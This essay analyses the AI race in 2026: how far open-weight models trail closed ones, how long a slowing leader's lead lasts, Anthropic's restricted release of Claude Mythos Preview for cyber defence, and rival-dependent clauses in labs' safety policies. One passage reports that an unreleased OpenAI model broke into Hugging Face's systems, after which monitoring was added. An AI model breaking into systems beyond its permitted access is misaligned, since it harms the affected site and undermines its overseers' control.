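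In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones, looking only at cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

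Other estimates use different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests hacking skills, and *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
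|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, counted at release | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Published questions | 4 to 6 months |
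| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of three months and of six or seven differ mostly because the tests measure different things. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, for example, ranked second and third on two general indexes when it appeared in July 2026. But in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), US and British government testers rated its hacking ability well below that of American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported scores of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

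Epoch AI made its cybersecurity estimate before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since. GLM-5.3 had also been out for about a month when Epoch AI made the estimate. Its lag would be closer to five or six months if counted from its release, which is well within the British institute's range.

The rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another can change the estimated lag by two months. For its estimate of general ability, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This lenient rule gives a lag of four months, while requiring a strictly higher score gives six.

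The lag doubles when the test questions are secret, which is perhaps the strongest evidence against the view that China has nearly caught up. Developers can tune a model to published tests, deliberately or not, and the larger lag on secret questions suggests that some open-weight developers have done so.

Extrapolated trends are even less reliable than single estimates. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend of a shrinking gap on one index and predicted, half in jest, that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had already seen the weakness in the prediction, since the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

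None of these figures measures exactly how far behind Chinese developers are. Some open-weight models come from other countries, including Meta's Llama 3.1, which was one of the strongest in mid-2024. Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed.

These measurements can partly test a forecast by Amodei. In May 2026 he said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By late September his company thought that models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release, had "now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). By that assessment, the rival came sooner than Amodei expected. But in October GLM-5.3 still scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, compared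 with 165 for Mythos Preview, so his forecast could still prove right.

### Models nobody outside can test

Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The same problem affects Epoch AI's estimate, because it uses only announcement and release dates.

The lag between public releases understates the leader's real lead if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. The real lead is the public lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. For example, if a US developer tests a finished model for four months before releasing it, a Chinese developer tests its own for one month, and the public lag is three months, the real lead is six months. If both wait equally long, the public lag equals the real lead.

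A US developer that tests for longer before release will therefore seem to lose ground to China even if its research is going as fast as ever. Commentators could take the shrinking gap between released models as proof that caution is eroding the country's lead, when the developer has only delayed its release.

### How long a lead lasts if the leader slows down

The size of the lead limits how much a leader can slow down without being overtaken, and Amodei treated it as such a limit when he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

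Let L be the lead in months, and suppose the leader slows to a fraction s of its rival's speed. Each month the rival covers one month's worth of progress at its own pace and the leader covers s, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s. It lasts

L/(1 − s) months.

| Leader's speed, as a share of the rival's | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 3 months | 6 months |
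| 1/2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3/4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9/10 | 30 months | 60 months |

The gentle slowdown in the bottom row lasts longer but does not create more time for safety work relative to progress. If the two developers' normal speeds are equal, a leader with a three-month lead that runs at half speed for six months makes three months' worth of progress, and so gains three months. At nine-tenths speed, it makes 27 months' worth of progress in 30 months and again gains three. A lead of L months provides L extra months in total, and the choice of speed determines only how long a period they are spread over.

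The disagreement between the estimates matters because a developer that overestimates its lead can slow down for too long. If it believes it is six months ahead and plans a year at half speed, but is really three months ahead, it will be overtaken halfway through. The relevant estimate also depends on the danger, so a developer that slows down to prepare for AI hacking needs the estimate of the lag in cybersecurity.

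A single US company has a much smaller lead, because its closest rivals are also American. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at the top of Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and a Google model had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. With L close to zero, the leader loses its place almost as soon as it slows down. US developers can use their lead over China to slow down only if they do so together.

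### What breaks the sum

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. In practice rivals learn from the leader's models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation makes the lead smaller to begin with but also harder to lose, because a rival that could only copy would have to slow down when the leader did and would never overtake it.

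Chinese developers do more than copy, however. Lambert attributes Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and tools. The more progress comes from such work, the more accurate the formula is.

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could make the US lead last longer by slowing Chinese developers. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If a chip shortage kept Chinese developers to 80% of the Americans' normal speed and the US slowed to half speed, s would be 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a three-month lead would last eight months instead of six.

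But Chinese developers are probably not that much slower. If they were, they would fall further behind each year, whereas Dborin's average lag stayed flat. The chip controls may still explain why Chinese developers are months behind, and without copying they might well be slower.

The calculation changes most if the rival also slows down. If both developers run at half speed, s equals 1 and the lead never runs out, however small it is. But a US developer would have trouble telling whether a Chinese rival had slowed down. If it could see only public releases, it might not notice for months that the rival had returned to full speed, and a three-month lead leaves little time to correct that mistake.

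## Claude Mythos Preview: holding a model back while rivals catch up

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a lead in one skill, finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model with that skill, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to organisations that could repair important software first. How much this helped depended on how soon a rival released a similar model.

### What Anthropic announced

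Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this as the company's first such review before wide internal use. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it wrote exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) without human help.

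The improvement in exploit writing was especially large. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

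On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which defenders would use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. The partners included Google, a competitor, but not OpenAI, an omission that the Council on Foreign Relations called conspicuous.

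Anthropic acted quickly because it expected other developers to catch up. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people less committed to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, according to a footnote in the system card. The company made a wider release conditional on progress on its own safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model. The condition did not include rivals' actions.

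In 2022 Anthropic told nobody that it was holding back its first chatbot. Rivals could see that it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview and could do the same with their own models, but they also learned what a model could now do.

### Anthropic's forecasts and the first rival

The announcement gave no date for when others would catch up, but Anthropic estimated at the time that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Amodei gave shorter figures at an event on 5 May, American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* reported. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, made another forecast about a larger group of developers.

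| Date of forecast | Who would catch up | When, counted from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April | Another AI company | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| 5 May | Other AI companies | About August 2026 |
| 5 May | Chinese developers | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| 2 June | "Many other AI companies" | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The first serious test of the April forecast came after 23 days. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10. On a set of expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported. Those gaps are too small to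 rank the two models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

By that measure, even the short end of Anthropic's forecast was wrong by more than five months. Later evidence was more favorable to the company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received in April. When the British institute tested the April version, the model completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

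Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Using this index, it estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A developer on the trend would therefore have needed seven months to match Mythos Preview, which is within Anthropic's range. OpenAI, already three months ahead of the trend, would have needed about four, which is close to Amodei's figure in May. These estimates are rough, with ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

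Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as similar. Defenders had about three weeks before a public model could take over a small, poorly defended network in a test, but probably some months before a rival could match Mythos Preview on the hardest exploits.

OpenAI would almost certainly have reached this level whatever Anthropic did. It could not have trained GPT-5.5 from scratch in three weeks, and 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in April that OpenAI was finding "similar results" with its own coding model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that keeps improving its coding models will reach the same level.

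It is harder to say when Google reached this level. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, but the Google model dates from November 2025. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had reached or come close to this level by late September, less than six months after the April announcement. Because the model's weights are open, Z.ai cannot choose who uses it.

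### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely but put strict guardrails on the public version. It reserved versions with fewer guardrails for vetted defenders in its Trusted Access programme. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that OpenAI also offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to security professionals. Trusted Access predates Glasswing, so OpenAI did not get the idea from Anthropic.

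OpenAI also responded to Anthropic commercially. In the week of the Mythos announcement, it told investors that its early spending on computing power gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). By early May, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, local governments and US allies join Trusted Access. Meanwhile, the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

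Anthropic widened access on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In the announcement, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacked them and went to a small number of trusted partners.

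The two announcements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps Anthropic had safeguards strong enough to stop attackers but not precise enough to let honest security researchers work. By then GPT-5.5 had been on sale for more than a month, which made holding back less useful, but the dates alone can't show whether Anthropic moved faster because of it.

The US government then ordered the suspension of all access to both models under its export control rules, according to a notice on Anthropic's website. By the autumn, Anthropic was offering newer versions. On 6 October it opened a programme with three access tiers for which security teams could apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. On 9 November it announced two versions of another model, again with the same underlying model for both. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards and is for general use, while organisations in cybersecurity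 or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer the public a version with safeguards and vetted customers one with fewer restrictions.

### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker to study whether defenders should get a new model first, and for how long. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks only the defender will have the model. Zero weeks means a public release. The developer can also impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both the defender and the attacker. These two then compete over up to three flaws for 48 weeks, and can each take one action a week.

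The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the defender's patch and work backwards from it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take 63 days to install it, a figure based on the industry's average repair time.

Each of these steps except shipping has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model in use. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate these chances from published test results. The weekly chance of writing an exploit, for instance, rises from 14% with Opus 4.6 to 26% with Mythos Preview.

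A step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker therefore needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

to have an exploit ready, and the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

to ship a patch. The same sum with the figures for Opus 4.6 gives the other entries below. They cover a single flaw and leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

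| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but it extends the attacker's lead from a week and a half to three weeks because the defender has more steps to complete. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes out first.

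The result is the same in the full game. Landolt and colleagues measure harm in units of one week's damage from an unpatched flaw. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent, but the defender's loss hardly changes, from 13.8 to 13.2. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the loss falls to 9.5.

Holding a model back also costs the developer money, which the paper sets at 0.05 units a week. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which saves the defender 3.48 units compared with a public release and costs the developer 1.2. If each week of delay cost more than about 0.145 units, a 24-week head start would be worse than releasing at once, though a shorter one might still be better. A bigger jump in ability justifies a longer head start.

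By this analysis, Anthropic was therefore right to give defenders access to Mythos Preview first. That conclusion held in 95% of 150 trials that varied the estimated probabilities, though every trial assumed a single flaw. How long the head start should last is much less certain. The best length for one flaw is only 12 weeks, but Mythos Preview found thousands. Landolt and colleagues say that their model identifies a strategy and not a precise duration. They also leave out safeguards, so their "public release" is riskier than OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's release of Fable 5.

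### If a rival may release first

Landolt and colleagues' game has only one developer, so the attacker can use only the old model until that developer releases the new one. They leave competition between labs to future work. This is a serious gap for Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 was on sale within about three weeks.

Suppose a rival releases an equally able model, without safeguards, after R weeks. Attackers can use that model from then on, so the first developer protects nobody by waiting longer and still faces the drawbacks of delay. If the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks in every week up to the 24th, the best head start is roughly R weeks or 24, whichever is shorter.

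A developer that doesn't know R should therefore avoid promising to hold its model back for a fixed period. If there is a 5% chance each week that an equally able rival model will appear, the head start has only a 29% chance of lasting 24 weeks, and on average it lasts about 14 of them. The developer should instead plan for 24 weeks and stop early if such a model appears. This conditional commitment is sensible because it ends early only once the protection has gone. The risk is that the developer will be too quick to judge a rival's model equally able.

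A very short head start is worth much less. A patch takes at least four actions in the model, so no defender could ship one in three weeks, although the defender would be further along when the attacker caught up. Real defenders can be quicker. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

GPT-5.5 did not fully end the defenders' head start if its guardrails kept most attackers from using its hacking capabilities. But a rival has little reason to wait for the date that suits defenders, because it gains the customers while software users everywhere bear the damage. The fear of losing those customers also makes each week of waiting more expensive for the first developer. Landolt and colleagues concede that even without a competitor, a developer's private costs can lead it to give defenders a shorter head start than is best for society.

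### Was it publicity?

*New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, published by Developments Today, reports that Altman criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases. He had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor's model, and his company also restricts its hacking models with the fewest safeguards.

Outsiders have made better objections. According to R&D World, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with conventional code-scanning tools or published a false-alarm rate for its hacking tests. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

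Epoch AI weighed these doubts in June and found them partly right. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and some of the surge in discoveries may have come from the extra money Glasswing put into looking. But the advance in writing exploits was real, and so was the danger, even though the announcement surely helped Anthropic's reputation. The ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restricted release, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

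R&D World also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Amodei said in May that Mythos used "a very tiny fraction" of the company's computing power and that increasing this tenfold would be no problem. That doesn't rule out a shortage, because only about 50 organisations were using Mythos at that point, and a general release could have needed far more than ten times as much computing power.

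### Who was left out, and what got fixed

Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked who benefits when the best models go to a few companies that already dominate the industry. *The Oracle's Gambit* can't answer this because it assumes a single defender that always has access, which a small hospital or water company in 2026 did not have.

One reply is that the large companies maintain software everyone else uses, so their patches protect outsiders too. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools. Jamie Dimon, whose bank JPMorganChase had early access, defended the limits in July by comparing a broad release to giving "ballistic missiles to individuals", Quartz (2026) reported. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worried about concentrated power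 but also warned that open models could become a greater danger than Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). Giving everyone the model would solve the problem of concentrated power but worsen the danger from open access.

The best-supported criticism of Glasswing is that it found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged at the launch that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found so far. A week later, Shane Fry, a security executive, told Fortune that "vulnerability discovery is outpacing patching." American Banker reported that Amodei spoke in May of tens of thousands of flaws and said that "only a small fraction have been fixed." By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

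Anthropic accepts that checking, reporting and patching flaws are now the bottleneck, and it has promised to move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It can also argue that the flaws already existed and that other companies' models would soon have found them. But a head start protects people only if it leads to patches that they install. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender's losses were more sensitive to the speed of writing and testing patches than to the speed of finding flaws.

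## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses about what rivals do

A developer that holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, has to decide what to do if a less careful company releases something similar. Some developers have said in advance how they would respond to rivals. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a careful rival that was ahead of it, and in 2025 reserved the right to lower its own safeguards in response to a careless one.

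### The 2018 promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter when it was a small non-profit research laboratory. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

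The Charter doesn't specify who would decide whether the rival had the right values and was careful enough, or how likely it was to succeed. By default OpenAI would decide, and it would lose the most by finding that the rival qualified. The rival would also have to agree, and a company in the lead might not want a competitor's staff looking at its research. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it must be on the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, which gives it a reason to keep competing for as long as possible.

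In theory, though, such a promise can make a race safer. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader is ahead by 0.3 and has a safety level of 0.5, and the follower can win by dropping its own to just under 0.2. Winning that way gives the follower about a 20% chance of a working AI, worth 1. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works half the time, and the follower then gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the leader. Letting the leader win is better when

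0.5(1 − e) > 0.2,

which means when e is below 0.6. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach a good outcome, so on paper its enmity was close to zero. A leader that believed this could stay at 0.5 and would not have to cut its safety to 0.3 to keep OpenAI from overtaking.

OpenAI made a similar argument. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the Charter's clause and a cap on investors' returns among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But a leading developer could rely on the clause's promise only if it knew that OpenAI considered it safety-conscious, and OpenAI never published a list of developers it saw that way.

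### The 2025 exception for careless rivals

The second text is the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy that came out the day before o3. The policy covers models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

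Under the rival clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one of these areas if another frontier developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It set itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
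4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, describes the trigger as a rival's release. The policy itself is broader and also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it. OpenAI could therefore respond to a model that a competitor used only internally, although it would have trouble confirming that the model existed, let alone what safeguards it had.

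| | Charter, 2018 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful rival is close to AGI | A rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI's response | Stop competing and assist | Possibly lower its own safeguards |
| Judge | Not named | Internal safety group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees |
| Disclosure | Not mentioned | Public acknowledgement and evidence |
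| Minimum kept | Not mentioned | More protective than the rival |

All the judges in the right-hand column belong to OpenAI.

If two labs both follow the rule, neither can start a race to the bottom, because each may lower its safeguards only in response to a lab with weaker ones and must then stay above that lab. But a developer that ignores the rule can start one. All the others may then drop to just above its level, so the least careful company with a dangerous model in effect sets the minimum for everyone. If that company publishes its model's weights, the minimum is close to nothing, since people who download a model can often train its refusals away.

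A less prominent provision may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it has to weigh is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models from other companies and the public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The group could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's were worse. None of the four conditions applies to this step, so OpenAI would not have to announce that it had made an exception.

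OpenAI's test for whether a model has reached High for biological weapons doesn't depend on what rivals do. It measures how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a model can't drop below the threshold merely because competitors now offer the same help. Under the policy, OpenAI can adjust only its safeguards in response to rivals.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, pointed out that the clause extends even to Critical models. The clause was least defined there, because the policy told staff to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and in April 2025 it had not specified any. Without them, nobody could tell how far OpenAI had lowered its requirements if it invoked the clause. The newsletter ailabwatch noted the missing safeguards at the time in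 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

### Whether either text still stands

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which neither repeats nor revokes the promise to stop and assist. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the statement with the earlier document and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

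The closest equivalent in the new text is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This forecasts cooperation but doesn't specify what would trigger it or require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he didn't explain why the new principles leave out the best-known promise in the old ones.

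The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then OpenAI (2026) was saying that the five new principles guided its work. The promise therefore seems to have lapsed in practice, though OpenAI never formally withdrew it.

The Preparedness Framework appears to have still been in use in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version and used its Critical threshold to classify the company's new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses each of the three areas. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had replaced the rival clause by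 then, though the rewrite may remove it.

OpenAI is not known to have invoked either text. The evidence is fairly clear for the Charter, because the company has kept competing with every other developer. A defender could reply that no rival has met the Charter's condition. Anthropic probably has the best claim to be a safety-conscious project, but in October 2026 its best model and OpenAI's were level on Epoch AI's index, and it would be odd to step aside for a company that isn't ahead. The condition is so loose that OpenAI could have given a similar answer in almost any year.

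The absence of an announcement is weaker evidence about the 2025 clause, because of the quieter provision on baseline risk. Still, OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that it did not use the clause to loosen its safeguards. By September, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 was approaching the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which seems to closely match the situation the clause describes. OpenAI had spent the previous weeks adding safeguards. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

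Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did mention rivals in the explanation. He told reporters that the company felt great urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Axios reported. He expected rivals to reach the same level and gave this as a reason to hurry safety work. Under the 2025 clause, by contrast, a rival reaching that level is a reason to relax safety requirements.

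Regulation may also have left OpenAI less room for exceptions. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework does. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards, and the rule has no exception that applies when competitors are careless. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the rule is less strict than it sounds.

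### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, had a broader condition than OpenAI's. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This condition could apply to the entire policy, whereas OpenAI's clause is triggered by one careless rival and covers one area of risk. The passage also had nothing like OpenAI's four conditions. Google DeepMind has since revised the document, so its position may have changed.

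The reasoning is strongest for theft. Suppose five labs have equally dangerous models, and a foreign spy agency that wants to steal one has a 60% chance of success against the worst-protected lab and 20% against each of the others. If the agency attacks only the easiest target, a better-protected lab that spends heavily to cut its own figure from 20% to 5% doesn't make the world safer, because the agency wouldn't have attacked it anyway. The spending helps only if the weakest lab also improves. Google DeepMind therefore had a good argument for collective action, but the same argument is much weaker as a reason to neglect safeguards against dangers that start inside its own models.

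Meta built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved the most serious category for a model that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a model would fall outside the category if people could already get the same help elsewhere. A competitor's release could therefore change a model's classification without Meta invoking an exception. OpenAI has acknowledged that Meta's policy partly informed its own criteria, but OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which avoids this problem.

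xAI took a different approach in its policy of August 2025 and set numerical limits for its own models. One was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects. Such a limit stays put when a rival behaves badly. It is only as good as the number, and one in 20 is generous to somebody willing to ask the same question 20 times.

### The marginal-risk argument

All of these conditions rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is how much danger one model adds to that already posed by others. If a rival has already created a serious danger, another developer's safety lapse may add little to it.

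In a hypothetical case, a careless rival's model creates a 2% chance of disaster each year, and a careful lab's model adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 points with weaker ones. If the lab weakens its safeguards, the total risk rises from 2.1% to 2.5%. Its managers could accurately describe this as a rise of less than half a point in a risk that is mostly somebody else's fault, or as a fivefold increase in their own contribution.

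The 0.4-point change is also not small in absolute terms. If the disaster would cause $200 billion in damage, near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe harm, the change has an expected cost of $800 million a year, and the lab would bear very little of that.

Suppose there are five careful labs. With full safeguards everywhere, the total is 2.5%. One after another, each lab looks at the current total and decides its own step is minor.

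| Labs that have relaxed | Total yearly risk | Rise caused by the latest lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | |
| 1 | 2.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 14% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 11% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 10% |

Each lab adds the same 0.4 points, but each addition looks smaller than the last because the earlier labs have raised the total. The argument for relaxing therefore becomes more persuasive each time a lab acts on it. Together the five labs have added two points, as much as the careless rival did, and the chance of at least one disaster over ten years rises from about 22% to 37%.

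OpenAI's second condition is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on what "meaningfully" means. If every lab treats a rise of less than half a point as not meaningful, all five pass. They would fail if each had to count the combined rise from all five doing the same, which is two points. OpenAI has not published a threshold or said whether it would count only its own rise or the combined one.

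The clause also has no rule for restoring safeguards after a lab relaxes them. Suppose the careless rival cuts its risk from 2% to 0.5%. The total would now be 1% if the five labs had kept their safeguards, but it is 3% with all five relaxed. Most of that 3% comes from labs that relaxed their safeguards only in response to the rival.

### When the argument is right

The sum above treats each lab's risk as independent of the other's, which is often wrong for deliberate misuse, because a criminal whom one chatbot turns away may go to another. Suppose 80% of the people who would exploit the careful lab's weaker safeguards would otherwise have used the rival's model. When the careful lab relaxes its safeguards, the risk from its own model rises by 0.4 points, but the risk from the rival's falls by 0.32, so the total rises by only 0.08. A single lab's safeguards achieve less when attackers have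 better alternatives. This is the strongest argument for the clause, and it applies most clearly when an equally capable model is free to download.

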